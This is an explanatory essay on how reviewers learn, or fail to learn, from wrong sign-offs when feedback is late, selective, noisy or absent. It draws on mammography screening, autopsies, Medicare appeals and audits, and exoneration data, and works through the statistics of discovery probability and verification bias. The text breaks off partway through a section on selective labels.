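# Learning from Oversight Failures When Ground Truth Arrives Late or Never

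## What is ground truth, and what does it tell a reviewer?

Many people check work before anyone uses it, including radiologists who read scans, auditors who go through claims and engineers who review code. They get better at checking partly by finding out which of their approvals were wrong. Some find out within days, while others find out years later, for only a handful of decisions, or never. This matters for AI because human review is a widely used safeguard. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act requires it, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction) stop to ask their users for approval. Yet much AI output has no later check. Open-ended text and code often have no single right answer to compare with. For research on the safety of advanced AI, *Automated alignment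 is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can safely deploy a system just to see whether the research was right.

In one medical case, the check did arrive. In 2018 a 57-year-old woman in Bergen, Norway, had a routine screening mammogram, and the screening programme cleared her. In 2019 doctors diagnosed an 18-millimetre, high-grade breast cancer. Six years after the diagnosis, three experienced radiologists who had the biopsy result reviewed the 2018 images and judged that the tumour had been visible. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes her case among 46 cancers that were found between one screening appointment and the next.

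Clearing the scan was a sign-off, a reviewer's decision to approve a piece of work for others to use or act on. The work was wrong because the scan did not show a healthy breast, so the sign-off was a false approval. The opposite mistake is a false rejection, which means refusing work that was right, such as calling a healthy woman back for more tests in screening. Ground truth is the fact of whether the work was right, and establishing it takes something more reliable than the review itself. A profession's reference standard is what it accepts in practice as ground truth, such as a biopsy, an appeal ruling or an audit, and it can also be wrong.

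Another of the Norwegian cases shows how much room that leaves. A 63-year-old woman had a scan in 2019, and in 2021 doctors found a 15-millimetre tumour of an early, non-invasive type. The three radiologists saw nothing in the 2019 images that would have justified calling her back, so they counted the clearance as correct. But an AI system had given the 2019 scan its highest risk score and marked the spot where the tumour later appeared. The radiologists did not see the AI's marks. This one hit is limited evidence, because 11 of the 27 scans that scored high enough to carry marks had the top mark in the wrong place. The biopsy shows that the woman had a tumour in 2021, but it cannot settle whether the 2019 clearance was a false approval. That depends on whether a competent reader should have seen a tumour two years earlier, and the reference standard for that is the opinion of more radiologists.

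Those opinions vary. The Norwegian panel called 8 of the 46 cancers missed and 19 correctly cleared, and found only faint or non-specific signs in the remaining 19. Moshina and colleagues note that earlier reviews of this kind put the missed share between 4 and 40%, depending on the method. Hindsight is one likely reason, because a tumour is easier to find in the old scan when the radiologist knows where it is. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) tried to limit this by having their radiologists look at the old scan before the diagnostic one. The Dutch radiologists in *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis* also began without the later images.

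### Telling good from bad, and knowing how often one is right

If reliable ground truth arrives, a reviewer can learn two separate things from it. One is how well they tell good work from bad, which is called discrimination. The other is how closely their confidence matches how often they are right, which is called calibration. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015), a review of the psychological research, reports that people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right only about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters are much better calibrated. When they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time.

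The table applies those two success rates to four imaginary reviewers. Each reviews 200 pieces of work, approves 100, and is 90% confident in every approval. The make-up of the piles is invented.

| Reviewer | Good items among the 200 | Right approvals out of 100 | Share of good items approved | Share of bad items approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 70 | 50% | 50% |
| B | 180 | 90 | 50% | 50% |
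| C | 100 | 70 | 70% | 30% |
| D | 100 | 90 | 90% | 10% |

B and D are perfectly calibrated, at least at this level of confidence, but B has no discrimination. B approves half of the good work and half of the bad, and got 90 approvals right only because 90% of the work was good to begin with. C is overconfident by 20 points but still much more useful than B, because only half of the work C reviews is good, while 70% of the work C approves is good.

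Correcting the two faults also requires different information. To correct calibration, a reviewer only needs an error count. If A or C learns that 30 of the last 100 approvals were wrong, but not which ones, either can start saying "70%". To improve discrimination, a reviewer has to know which items were wrong and how they differed from the rest. Measuring discrimination also requires some information about the 100 items the reviewer rejected, because the last two columns depend on it.

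Experiments seldom separate the two cleanly. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023) randomised 125 Dutch medical interns into three groups and had them diagnose 20 chest X-rays. One group got no feedback, the second learned only whether each answer was right, and the third got the correct diagnosis with an explanation of how to spot it. All three then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback and got 49%, 65% and 68% right, respectively. Average confidence differed much less, at 57% in the group without feedback and 64% in both of the others.

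On average, interns who received no feedback were overconfident by about 8 points, while those who received it were not overconfident. Feedback raised the interns' confidence, but it raised their accuracy more. Staal and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the interns became better judges of their own accuracy or simply more accurate. Their main measure of calibration, a statistic for how closely confidence tracked accuracy, rose from 0.05 without feedback to 0.12 and 0.19 with it. Even 0.19 is a weak relationship, and the statistic does not detect constant overconfidence, so an intern who was always exactly 20 points too sure would get a perfect score.

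Feedback did not improve calibration on the difficult X-rays, though the test included only two of them. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result for doctors in specialist training. Giving them the correct diagnosis did not improve their calibration on harder cases, and it left them underconfident in diagnoses that were right. An overconfident doctor may stop considering alternatives too early, but underconfidence is also harmful because it leads to needless tests and slower diagnosis. Learning the truth about past cases therefore does not guarantee better judgement on later hard ones.

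### From a wrong sign-off to a changed practice

Outside an experiment nobody hands the reviewer an answer sheet. For people to learn from a wrong sign-off, five things have to happen in order:

1. The error has a consequence.
2. Someone notices the consequence.
3. Someone traces it back to the sign-off.
4. The reviewer hears about it.
5. The institution changes something.

*In Conversation With… Gordon Schiff, MD* (2018), an interview on the US patient-safety website PSNet, gives examples of how most of these go wrong. Schiff is a Harvard physician who studies diagnostic error. Many illnesses clear up by themselves, so a wrong diagnosis may have no visible consequence. When hospital staff mix up two patients' blood samples and get an odd sodium reading, they repeat the test and think no more about it. When a similar mix-up happened with breast biopsies, a woman named Linda McDougal had a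 mastectomy for a cancer she did not have. The lapses are much the same, but only the one that did harm is likely to prompt an inquiry. Schiff therefore distinguishes the faulty process, the wrong diagnosis and the harm to the patient, and describes them as three circles that only partly overlap.

Consequences can also go unnoticed, for instance when a drug masks the symptoms of the disease that the doctor missed. A doctor who does notice them may be unable to trace them to a missed finding. When a patient turns out to have lymphoma, a reviewer might wonder whether the doctor should have felt an enlarged spleen three weeks earlier, but Schiff asks how anyone knows that it was enlarged then.

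Breast screening has an advantage here because the old images still exist, but someone has to reread them. *Impact of Risk Factors on Different Interval Cancer Subtypes* covers a programme in which 1,653 cancers surfaced after a clear screen. Radiologists classified 1,012 of them and found 235 false approvals. The other 641 have no classification, so nobody can say how many of those the readers had missed. Even when rereading confirms a miss, it may not show why it happened. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* distinguishes between cancers the radiologist didn't see and cancers the radiologist saw but judged harmless. Training someone to search more thoroughly will do little to prevent the second kind of miss.

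The outcome then has to reach whoever made the original decision. If Schiff sends a patient home with back pain and the patient later turns up at another hospital with a spinal abscess, Schiff may hear of it only through a malpractice suit, if at all. Patients who are angry about a missed diagnosis are among those who don't come back. Staal and colleagues observe that clinicians who get no feedback often interpret that as positive feedback.

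Schiff gives an example of institutional change from his own practice. The error was a lost result rather than a mistaken approval, but it called for the same kind of change. A chest X-ray showed a nodule in a patient's lung, and he ordered a CT scan at once. He found the worrying CT result only when she came to the clinic six months later. The radiologist had assumed he knew, and the patient had assumed that no news was good news. She later died of lung cancer, though the surgeon thought the delay had made no real difference to the stage of her disease. The hospital has since built a system that requires doctors to acknowledge such results, reminds them, tracks what happens next and can order follow-up scans automatically. But the fix had not spread to every hospital, and Schiff said the same error was still happening every day elsewhere in the country.

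Because each step depends on the one before, modest losses add up. If each step works 80% of the time, independently of the others, someone recognises that the sign-off was wrong for about half of all errors (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and only a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) lead to any change. These rates are made up, and real ones vary widely between professions. A false approval's discovery probability is the chance that someone recognises it as false within a stated period, and its discovery delay is the time this takes.

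### Late, selective, noisy and absent feedback

Accurate feedback can come too late to be of much use. Someone who chooses a retirement fund at 30 may not learn until 65 whether it was a good choice. A reviewer in that position keeps approving the same kind of mistake in the meantime, and may have forgotten their reasons by the time the answer arrives.

Selective feedback covers only some decisions. A manager sees how the people she hired turn out but never sees how the candidates she rejected would have done, so she cannot tell whether the qualities she looks for predict success. This is called selective verification when the decision itself affects which cases anyone checks. It also happens in breast screening, where the women radiologists call back have further tests but those they clear have none until the next round unless a tumour becomes noticeable. More data of the same kind does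 not fix this. Larrick and Feiler describe shop managers who sell out and know that demand exceeded their stock, but not by how much. Over time, such managers underestimate demand, even with training and a financial reward for accuracy.

Pooling several partial sources doesn't necessarily help either. The US National Academies' *The Path to Improve Diagnosis and Reduce Diagnostic Error* warns against simply adding up what post-mortems, record reviews and malpractice claims reveal, because they cover different groups of patients.

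Feedback is noisy when the outcome is known but depends on much besides the decision. For example, a man takes a cold remedy and feels better within the week, as he probably would have without it. Emergency doctors face a more serious version of this problem, because a patient's later condition also depends on the treatment others give and on what the patient does at home. An unreliable reference standard adds noise too. If a different panel had reread the 46 Norwegian scans, it might have reached the opposite verdict on some of the radiologists who first cleared them.

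Feedback is absent when a reviewer never learns whether a judgment was right. A clinical psychologist, for example, may never learn for certain whether a patient had the condition she diagnosed. If she doesn't, she can't tell a faultless record from a long run of undiscovered errors. She can rely only on her own sense of having judged well, and Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, concluded that this sense is not a reliable indicator of accuracy.

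## How often do professionals find out that a sign-off was wrong?

Professionals find out less often than one might expect. Doctors, insurers and courts all have ways of catching errors after the fact, but each check has to be triggered by something, such as a patient contesting a refusal or a woman noticing a lump, and most decisions never trigger one. The checks also differ in how long they take and in whether they expose false approvals or false rejections.

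### Breast screening

Radiologists who call a woman back after a mammogram usually find out within weeks whether she has cancer, through more imaging and, if doubt remains, a biopsy. But they call back very few women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives interim figures from MASAI, a large Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. In the group without AI, radiologists called back 2.0% of the women, and about three quarters of those recalls were false alarms. The radiologists could learn of these false rejections almost at once. The other 98% of women went home without further tests.

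If the radiologists missed a cancer among that 98%, doctors may diagnose it before the next screening round. It is then called an interval cancer. Among the MASAI women screened without AI, 1.76 in every 1,000 had one. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that screening in Germany found only 70 to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, even though two radiologists read each scan.

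At the Swedish rate, a radiologist who clears 5,000 women a year can expect about nine of them to have an interval cancer. The Norwegian panel in the previous section judged that radiologists had missed roughly one in six of its 46 cases. If the same share holds, she has one or two false approvals a year to learn from, and only if someone rereads the old scans and tells her the result. This count leaves out missed tumours that cause no symptoms before the next appointment, because those found at that appointment are recorded as successful detections.

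US law requires mammography facilities to check positive results more strictly than clearances. Regulations under the Mammography Quality Standards Act require every facility to follow up all positive mammograms, compare the pathology results with the radiologist's report, and analyse each radiologist's figures at least once a year. If a facility learns that a woman it screened later had breast cancer, it must also review her earlier images. But it does not have to look for such cases, so it may never hear of a cancer diagnosed at another hospital.

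### What MASAI had to wait for

The MASAI trial's organisers needed years to find out whether AI support would change the number of interval cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In one, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, an AI system assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

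In the interim analysis, published in 2023 and covering the first 80,033 women, screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the figures for the whole trial were 6.4 and 5.0, with 44% less reading work for the radiologists. These detection figures could not show how many cancers were missed in either group. To find out, the researchers had to follow the women for about two years after screening. They published those results in January 2026, nearly five years after the first woman joined.

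Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial included more than 100,000 women and took years, and it found roughly 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other.

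The trial also reports that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom the radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The higher sensitivity is much weaker evidence of fewer misses than it appears, because sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. For the AI group, that is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Sensitivity therefore rises whenever screening finds more tumours, even if interval cancers stay the same. The AI group had 1.4 more screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra tumours apparently would not have surfaced within two years. Some would have turned up later, and some might never have caused trouble, but no amount of follow-up can establish which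 is true for a particular woman.

Researchers can find out sooner whether radiologists missed a cancer by giving another test to women who have just been cleared. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a trial that invited women with a clear mammogram but an AI risk score in the top 6.9%, and randomly assigned them to have an MRI scan or not. The scans found about 64 cancers per 1,000 examinations, a very high rate for women who had just had a clear result. Because equipment is expensive and qualified staff are scarce, the researchers used AI to choose whom to scan, so the result gives no estimate of how many cancers radiologists missed among women with lower scores.

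### Autopsy

An autopsy can reveal a disease that doctors missed or one they diagnosed that the patient did not have. It comes too late to help the patient, but the doctors could still learn from it. In *Changes in rates of autopsy-detected diagnostic errors over time*, Shojania, Burton and colleagues (2003) combined 53 sets of autopsies. In the median set, 23.5% of autopsies found a major error, meaning that doctors had missed the main disease or the cause of death, and 9.0% found an error that might have affected whether the patient survived.

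Those rates don't apply to everyone who dies, because doctors tend to request autopsies in puzzling cases. Shojania and colleagues tried to correct for this, and estimated that a US hospital that autopsied 5% of its dead, roughly the national average then, would find major errors in about 24% of those autopsies. If it autopsied everyone, it would find them in about 8%. A hospital that assumed its autopsied patients were typical would overestimate its error rate about threefold, and it would still miss most of its actual errors because nobody had examined those patients.

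Autopsies have also become rarer, falling from 19.3% of US deaths in 1972 to 8.5% in 2007, according to the National Center for Health Statistics. Many autopsies follow injuries or poisonings and are done to establish how someone died, not to check whether a doctor's diagnosis was right.

### Insurance appeals and payment audits

Health insurers in the United States often require prior authorisation, so a doctor must get approval before giving a treatment. Nearly everyone in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, needs it for some services. Approving a request is a sign-off, and refusing one that met the rules is a false rejection.

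According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers approved 48.7 million requests in full in 2024 and denied 4.1 million wholly or partly. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered. That works out to about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, with about 3.6 million denials never appealed.

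These figures don't show that four in five denials were wrong. People presumably tend to appeal when they expect to win. KFF also points out that a reversal may only mean that the first request lacked the right documents, in which case the reviewer made a reasonable decision on what was there. And the appeals went to the same insurers that had issued the denials, so each denial was checked only against the insurer's own second review.

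Comparing insurers does not settle the matter. At Kaiser, patients and doctors appealed 1.6% of denials and won 51% of the time, while at Centene they won 95.5% of the time. Centene's first reviewers may have been far too strict, or its appeal reviewers may have been more generous. Rates also vary within traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly. In 2022, suppliers and patients appealed 1.5% of denials for medical equipment and won nearly two thirds of those appeals. For non-emergency ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6% and won about a quarter. This could mean that people contest only their strongest cases when appeals are rare, but Kaiser does not fit that pattern because its appeal rate was low and its success rate was also relatively low.

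Appeals provide almost no evidence about whether approvals were correct, and a reviewer who approved every request would never lose one. If an insurer approves a treatment that the patient did not need, neither the doctor nor the patient has a reason to complain, because both got what they asked for.

Under some rules, past approvals count as evidence that further checking is unnecessary. In December 2025, Medicare issued a rule that lets certain equipment suppliers skip prior authorisation if, for example, reviewers have approved at least 90% of their requests. A high approval rate could mean that the supplier's requests were sound or that the reviewers were lenient.

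Wrongful approvals come to light only if someone looks for them. Each year, reviewers for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, check a random sample of roughly 50,000 traditional Medicare claims against the medical records. In its 2024 report, CMS estimated that 7.66% of spending on claims from July 2022 to June 2023, or $31.7 billion, was improper. Because the sample is random, CMS can estimate an error rate for claims it never examined, which it could not do from appeals. But traditional Medicare handles about a billion claims a year, so the reviewers find very few of the individual errors. Missing paperwork also accounts for much of the total, and a poorly documented payment may still have been for care the patient needed.

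The separate audit of Medicare Advantage has been much slower. CMS pays these insurers more for sicker members, and its auditors check whether medical records support the diagnoses the insurers report. In May 2025 CMS said it was several years behind. It had been auditing about 60 plans a year and checking 35 records in each. It still had to finish the audits for 2018 to 2024, and its last significant recovery of overpayments had come from an audit of 2007 payments. An employee who approved a dubious diagnosis code in 2018 could easily have changed jobs before an auditor looked at it.

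### Courts

A criminal conviction is a sign-off on the prosecution's case, and a wrongful conviction is a false approval. In the United States, appeals generally concern procedural errors and rarely exonerate anyone, as *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse* explains. Exonerations usually come later, when new evidence emerges. But about 95% of felony convictions rest on guilty pleas, and few of those are ever reviewed, according to Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*.

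This makes it easy to confuse the errors people have discovered with the errors that exist. In 2006 the Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027%. That figure is the number of known exonerations, almost all for murder and rape, divided by the number of all felony convictions, including those for burglary and tax evasion. Calculating the rate this way assumes that every conviction nobody had re-examined was correct.

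Gross and colleagues studied death sentences because people examine these convictions so closely that most errors might eventually emerge. Nearly all defendants on death row have lawyers, and courts usually review their cases several times. Of the 7,482 people sentenced to death in the US between 1973 and 2004, 117 (1.6%) had been exonerated or had begun the proceedings that led to exoneration by the end of 2004. That figure underestimates the rate of false convictions, partly because some prisoners had been sentenced too recently for errors to emerge. Many others had left death row because courts reduced their sentences to life imprisonment. After that, lawyers and judges paid much less attention to their cases, and the rate of exoneration was only about an eighth as high.

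The study therefore estimated how many prisoners would be exonerated if all of them stayed under threat of execution. It used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when some patients leave a study before it ends. In an invented example, 100 prisoners are on death row. Courts exonerate two in the first ten years, and 48 more leave for other reasons at the end of that period. Over the next ten years, courts exonerate one of the remaining 50. A plain count gives three exonerations in 100, or 3%, but it treats the 48 who left as correctly convicted. Survival analysis instead calculates the chance of exoneration in each period among the prisoners still there, then combines the two chances: 1 − (1 − 2/100) × (1 − 1/50) ≈ 4%.

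Applied to the real data, the method gives an exoneration rate of 4.1% after 21.4 years (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 5.2%). It assumes that prisoners who left death row would have been exonerated at the same rate as those who stayed, which is doubtful. Courts may be more willing to reduce a sentence when they suspect that the prisoner is innocent, and they may take more care before an execution. Gross and colleagues therefore assumed instead that executed prisoners had no chance of exoneration and resentenced prisoners had twice the average chance, which raised the estimate to 4.4%.

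The 4.1% estimate could be too high or too low. Exoneration is an official decision, and some exonerated prisoners may be guilty. If one in ten were, the estimate would fall to 3.7%. But the calculation treats everyone still on death row after 21.4 years as guilty, which is why the study calls 4.1% conservative. If the estimate is right, fewer than half of the innocent defendants sentenced to death had been exonerated by the end of 2004, even though their convictions were the most closely examined in the country. The study warns against applying its figure to other crimes, where the error rate and the chance of discovery may be very different.

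Even successful challenges take a long time. In death penalty cases, the average gap between conviction and exoneration was 10.1 years, and the longest was 33. For crimes of all kinds, the National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 147 exonerations in 2024, and the people exonerated had spent an average of 13.5 years in prison. One of them, Sandra Hemme, had served more than 43 years for murder after she falsely confessed and the prosecution withheld evidence in her favour.

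The Registry also learns of some exonerations late. Harold Levy's *April 14* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the Registry's next report, lists 97 exonerations for 2025 and eleven additional ones from 2024 that the Registry had learned of in the meantime.

A prisoner's chance of exoneration depends partly on whether an organisation takes up the case. Innocence organisations, or units in prosecutors' offices that review old convictions, took part in 63% of the 2024 exonerations. Such help is less common in Europe. *European exonerations* found that 132 of 144 exonerations happened without any formal review body.

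Laboratory tests sometimes reveal wrongful convictions that years of litigation cannot. In Harris County, Texas, courts accepted guilty pleas to drug possession from scores of people without waiting for the lab results. The tests, which provided a reliable reference standard, later showed that these people had not been carrying illegal drugs. A review unit in the prosecutor's office helped to uncover the pattern.

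Wrongful acquittals hardly ever come to light in this way. US prosecutors generally cannot retry an acquitted person for the same crime, so they have little reason to keep investigating. A jury that acquits a guilty person will probably never learn of its mistake.

### The channels compared

| Channel | What triggers the check | Decisions it reaches | Delay | Errors it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
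| Recall and biopsy | A radiologist suspects cancer | About 2% of screens in MASAI | Usually weeks | False rejections |
| Interval cancer | A diagnosis after a clear screen | Clearances where a cancer surfaces before the next round | Up to about two years, then rereading | False approvals, if reviewers judge that the tumour was visible |
| US mammography audit | A yearly legal duty | All positive mammograms, and negative ones if the facility hears of a later cancer | Months to years | Mainly false rejections |
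| Autopsy | A death, and then a request or official inquiry | 8.5% of US deaths in 2007 | Only after death | Missed and mistaken diagnoses |
| Prior-authorisation appeal | A patient or doctor contests a denial | 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024 | Usually weeks to months | False rejections |
| Medicare payment audit | CMS selects claims or insurers | A small sample | One year to many | Mainly false approvals |
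| Review of old convictions | New evidence, often with help from a lawyer or review unit | Few convictions outside death row | Often more than ten years | False approvals |

Appeals and exonerations both depend on a person who suffers from the error and knows about it. A patient whose insurer refuses a scan can complain, and so can an innocent prisoner. The opposite errors, needless treatment and the acquittal of a guilty person, leave nobody who both suffers from the error and knows about it. A woman whose cancer is missed suffers from the error but does not know about it until she has symptoms or another test. A profession may therefore hear much more about one kind of mistake than the other, regardless of which is more common.

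Random sampling avoids this problem, and CMS's sample of traditional Medicare claims is the only check in the table that uses it. A random audit can find errors that nobody has complained about, provided the auditors can recognise them.

### When the reference standard is another opinion

Errors can be hard to recognise even when the answer looks like a laboratory fact. A breast biopsy diagnosis is a pathologist's interpretation of tissue under a microscope, though doctors treat it as the final word on whether a woman has cancer. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, tested how far pathologists agree. Three internationally recognised experts independently diagnosed each of 240 biopsies, then settled their differences in discussion. Another 115 practising pathologists each diagnosed 60 of the cases from a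 single slide per case, for 6,900 diagnoses in all.

The practising pathologists agreed with the panel 75.3% of the time. The rate depended heavily on the diagnosis:

| Panel's diagnosis | Practising pathologists who agreed | More serious diagnosis than the panel's | Less serious diagnosis than the panel's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, without abnormal cells | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of cancer) | 48% | 17% | 35% |
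| Ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells still confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

A radiologist who recalls a woman with invasive cancer can be fairly sure that the biopsy will confirm it. With atypia, the feedback may depend on which pathologist reads the slide. The same slide could lead to regular monitoring, no further action or cancer treatment, and the radiologist would accept whichever result came back as the truth about whether the recall was right.

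The study measured how often 115 pathologists agreed with a panel of three respected experts, and nobody checked the panel's diagnoses against later illness. The pathologists disagreed with the panel in a quarter of cases, but the panel was not necessarily right in those cases. The three experts had all given the same initial diagnosis in only 75% of cases, and for atypia their independent diagnoses matched their own final verdict 80% of the time. Elmore and colleagues say there is no evidence that the panel's classifications predict what happens to patients better than those of the other pathologists.

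The figures also exaggerate the disagreement in everyday practice. Elmore and colleagues chose many difficult cases, and pathologists at work can look at more slides, order extra tests and ask a colleague. Most biopsies are benign, and when the researchers adjusted for the usual mix of cases in 2016, they estimated that the panel would confirm about 92% of diagnoses. The pathologists in the study also had some sense of when they might be wrong, agreeing with the panel 79% of the time when they were confident and 60% when they were not.

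### Overdiagnosis

Even a perfect pathologist could not catch some errors, such as overdiagnosis, which means finding a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death, either because it would not have grown or because the woman would have died of something else first. The radiologist correctly saw a tumour and the pathologist correctly called it cancer, but the woman may have surgery, radiation or hormone treatment that does her no good.

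Neither she nor her doctors can find out that this happened, because treating the tumour prevents them from seeing what it would have done if left alone. If she is well ten years later, the treatment may have saved her, or she may never have needed it. The radiologist receives only positive feedback. The biopsy confirmed the cancer, the patient survived, and the annual audit counts the recall as correct. Overdiagnosed women may be grateful to the doctors who treated them and have no reason to suspect that anything went wrong.

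This complicates the MASAI result. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes the additional cancers in the AI group as a sign of real benefit, because most were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, the kind screening is meant to catch early. But an invasive tumour that would never have caused harm could look the same at diagnosis, so these features cannot rule out overdiagnosis. A lower rate of advanced cancer in later screening rounds, or fewer deaths, would be stronger evidence of benefit, but both take longer to measure than interval cancers.

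Researchers can estimate how common overdiagnosis is in a group, but they can't tell which patients were overdiagnosed. They compare screened with unscreened populations, or model how tumours grow and how often people die of other causes. Ryser, Lange and colleagues used such a model in 2022 to estimate that about 15% of the cancers found by screening US women every two years between the ages of 50 and 74 were overdiagnosed, with a plausible range from 9 to 27%.

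## What can be learned, in principle, from late, partial or missing outcomes?

Suppose a reviewer has approved 1,000 pieces of work and nobody has found a mistake in any of them. How much we can infer about the reviewer's care depends on how likely mistakes are to be discovered. If they almost never are, a careless reviewer could easily have the same record.

### What a clean record proves

Call the share of her sign-offs that are false approvals p, and the discovery probability d. Each sign-off then has a p × d chance of becoming a known error. If the sign-offs are independent of one another, the chance that n of them produce no known error is (1 − p × d)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the highest error rate that is still plausible is the one that would leave only a 5% chance of such a clean record. Setting the expression to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly

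p = 3 / (n × d)

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers use the version with d = 1 for side effects that no patient in a trial has had.

| Discovery probability (d) | Highest plausible error rate after 1,000 clean sign-offs | Clean sign-offs needed to show an error rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 0.05 | 6% | 6,000 |
| 0.003 | 100% | 100,000 |

In the last row, the record of 1,000 sign-offs carries no useful information. Even if all of them were wrong, only about three errors would be discovered on average, with a 5% chance of discovering none.

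These bounds assume that someone knows d. Usually nobody does, and it can't be estimated from the record, because p and d affect the record only through their product. A reviewer who is wrong 1% of the time, with half of her mistakes discovered, has about five known errors per 1,000 sign-offs. So does a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time, with 5% of his mistakes discovered. After a million sign-offs each, their employer would have a precise estimate of 0.5% for both but still wouldn't know which reviewer was more accurate. For the same reason, if known errors halve after a team adopts a new tool, the reviewers may have become more accurate, or they may be hearing about a smaller share of their mistakes.

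Past errors are a poor guide to d, because the recorded ones are only those that somebody discovered. It has to be estimated another way, such as by auditing randomly chosen sign-offs. Justice Scalia's figure for wrongful convictions in effect set d at 1 for every crime, which treats every wrongful conviction as discovered.

### Sign-offs made while waiting

If the reviewer approves 200 outputs a day and learns whether each one was correct 90 days later, she will have approved 18,000 before she gets any feedback. At an error rate of 1%, about 180 of those approvals are wrong, and people may already be relying on the outputs.

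With faster tools she might review 2,000 outputs a day, but an illness or a legal dispute would take as long to develop as before. She would then sign off 180,000 outputs before the first correction, including 1,800 false approvals. The first correction would have to arrive within nine days to keep the total at 18,000 outputs.

A low discovery probability makes the wait even longer. If she signs off 200 outputs a day, with a 1% error rate and a 0.003 probability that an error is ever discovered, she makes a mistake that someone will eventually discover about once every 167 days. With the 90-day delay, she can expect to sign off more than 51,000 outputs before anyone corrects her.

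### Checking only what the reviewer flags

In many kinds of review, the reviewer's decision determines whether anyone checks the work. For example, a reviewer might receive 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad. She flags 60 of the bad ones and 300 good ones, and a specialist with a perfect test checks only those 360.

| | Bad outputs | Good outputs | Does anyone check them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 300 | Yes |
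| Approved | 40 | 9,600 | No |

The specialist checks only the outputs that the reviewer flagged, and finds that 60 of them are bad. The reviewer's apparent sensitivity, the share of bad outputs she caught, is therefore 100%, although her true sensitivity is 60%. Her apparent specificity, the share of good outputs she approved, is 0%, because the specialist sees none of the good outputs she approved. Her true specificity is 97%, since she approved 9,600 of the 9,900 good outputs.

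The checks do correctly show that 60 of her 360 flags (17%) were justified. But the only mistakes she hears about are needless flags, so she could reasonably conclude that she is too strict and start approving more. Her feedback would not show her the additional bad outputs she let through.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above a threshold, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre, so little is known about how many men below it have cancer. Researchers often overlook the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, of which 26% had unrecognised verification bias, and a later review that found the bias in 54% of 112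 studies in major journals.

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains a correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983, which uses the proportion of checked people who have the disease to estimate how many unchecked people have it. To apply it to the reviewer, someone has to check some of her approvals. Suppose an auditor checks one in 20 of them at random, or 482 outputs. On average he will find two bad ones, which implies 40 among all her approvals and gives the correct sensitivity of 60%.

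With an average of only two, the estimate depends heavily on chance. There is a 13% chance that he finds none, in which case her sensitivity still appears to be 100%, and a 14% chance that he finds four or more, which would put it at 43% or lower. A simulation study of the Begg and Greenes method also found such corrections inadequate when there are few missed cases. This makes careful reviewers harder to assess, because they leave fewer missed cases for an audit to find.

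The correction cannot work if nobody checks any approvals. It can also fail if the checks leave out a whole category of approvals. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the usual methods require every case to have some chance of being checked. When experts all find a certain kind of case easy and decide it the same way, those cases may never be checked. The experts may well be right about them, but nobody can confirm that from the data.

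### Comparing two reviewers without knowing either one's error rate

In lending and hiring, nobody learns how rejected applicants would have done. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017, a label being a recorded outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues studied it in 2018 in bail decisions, where a judge can learn whether a released defendant committed a crime but not whether a jailed one would have.

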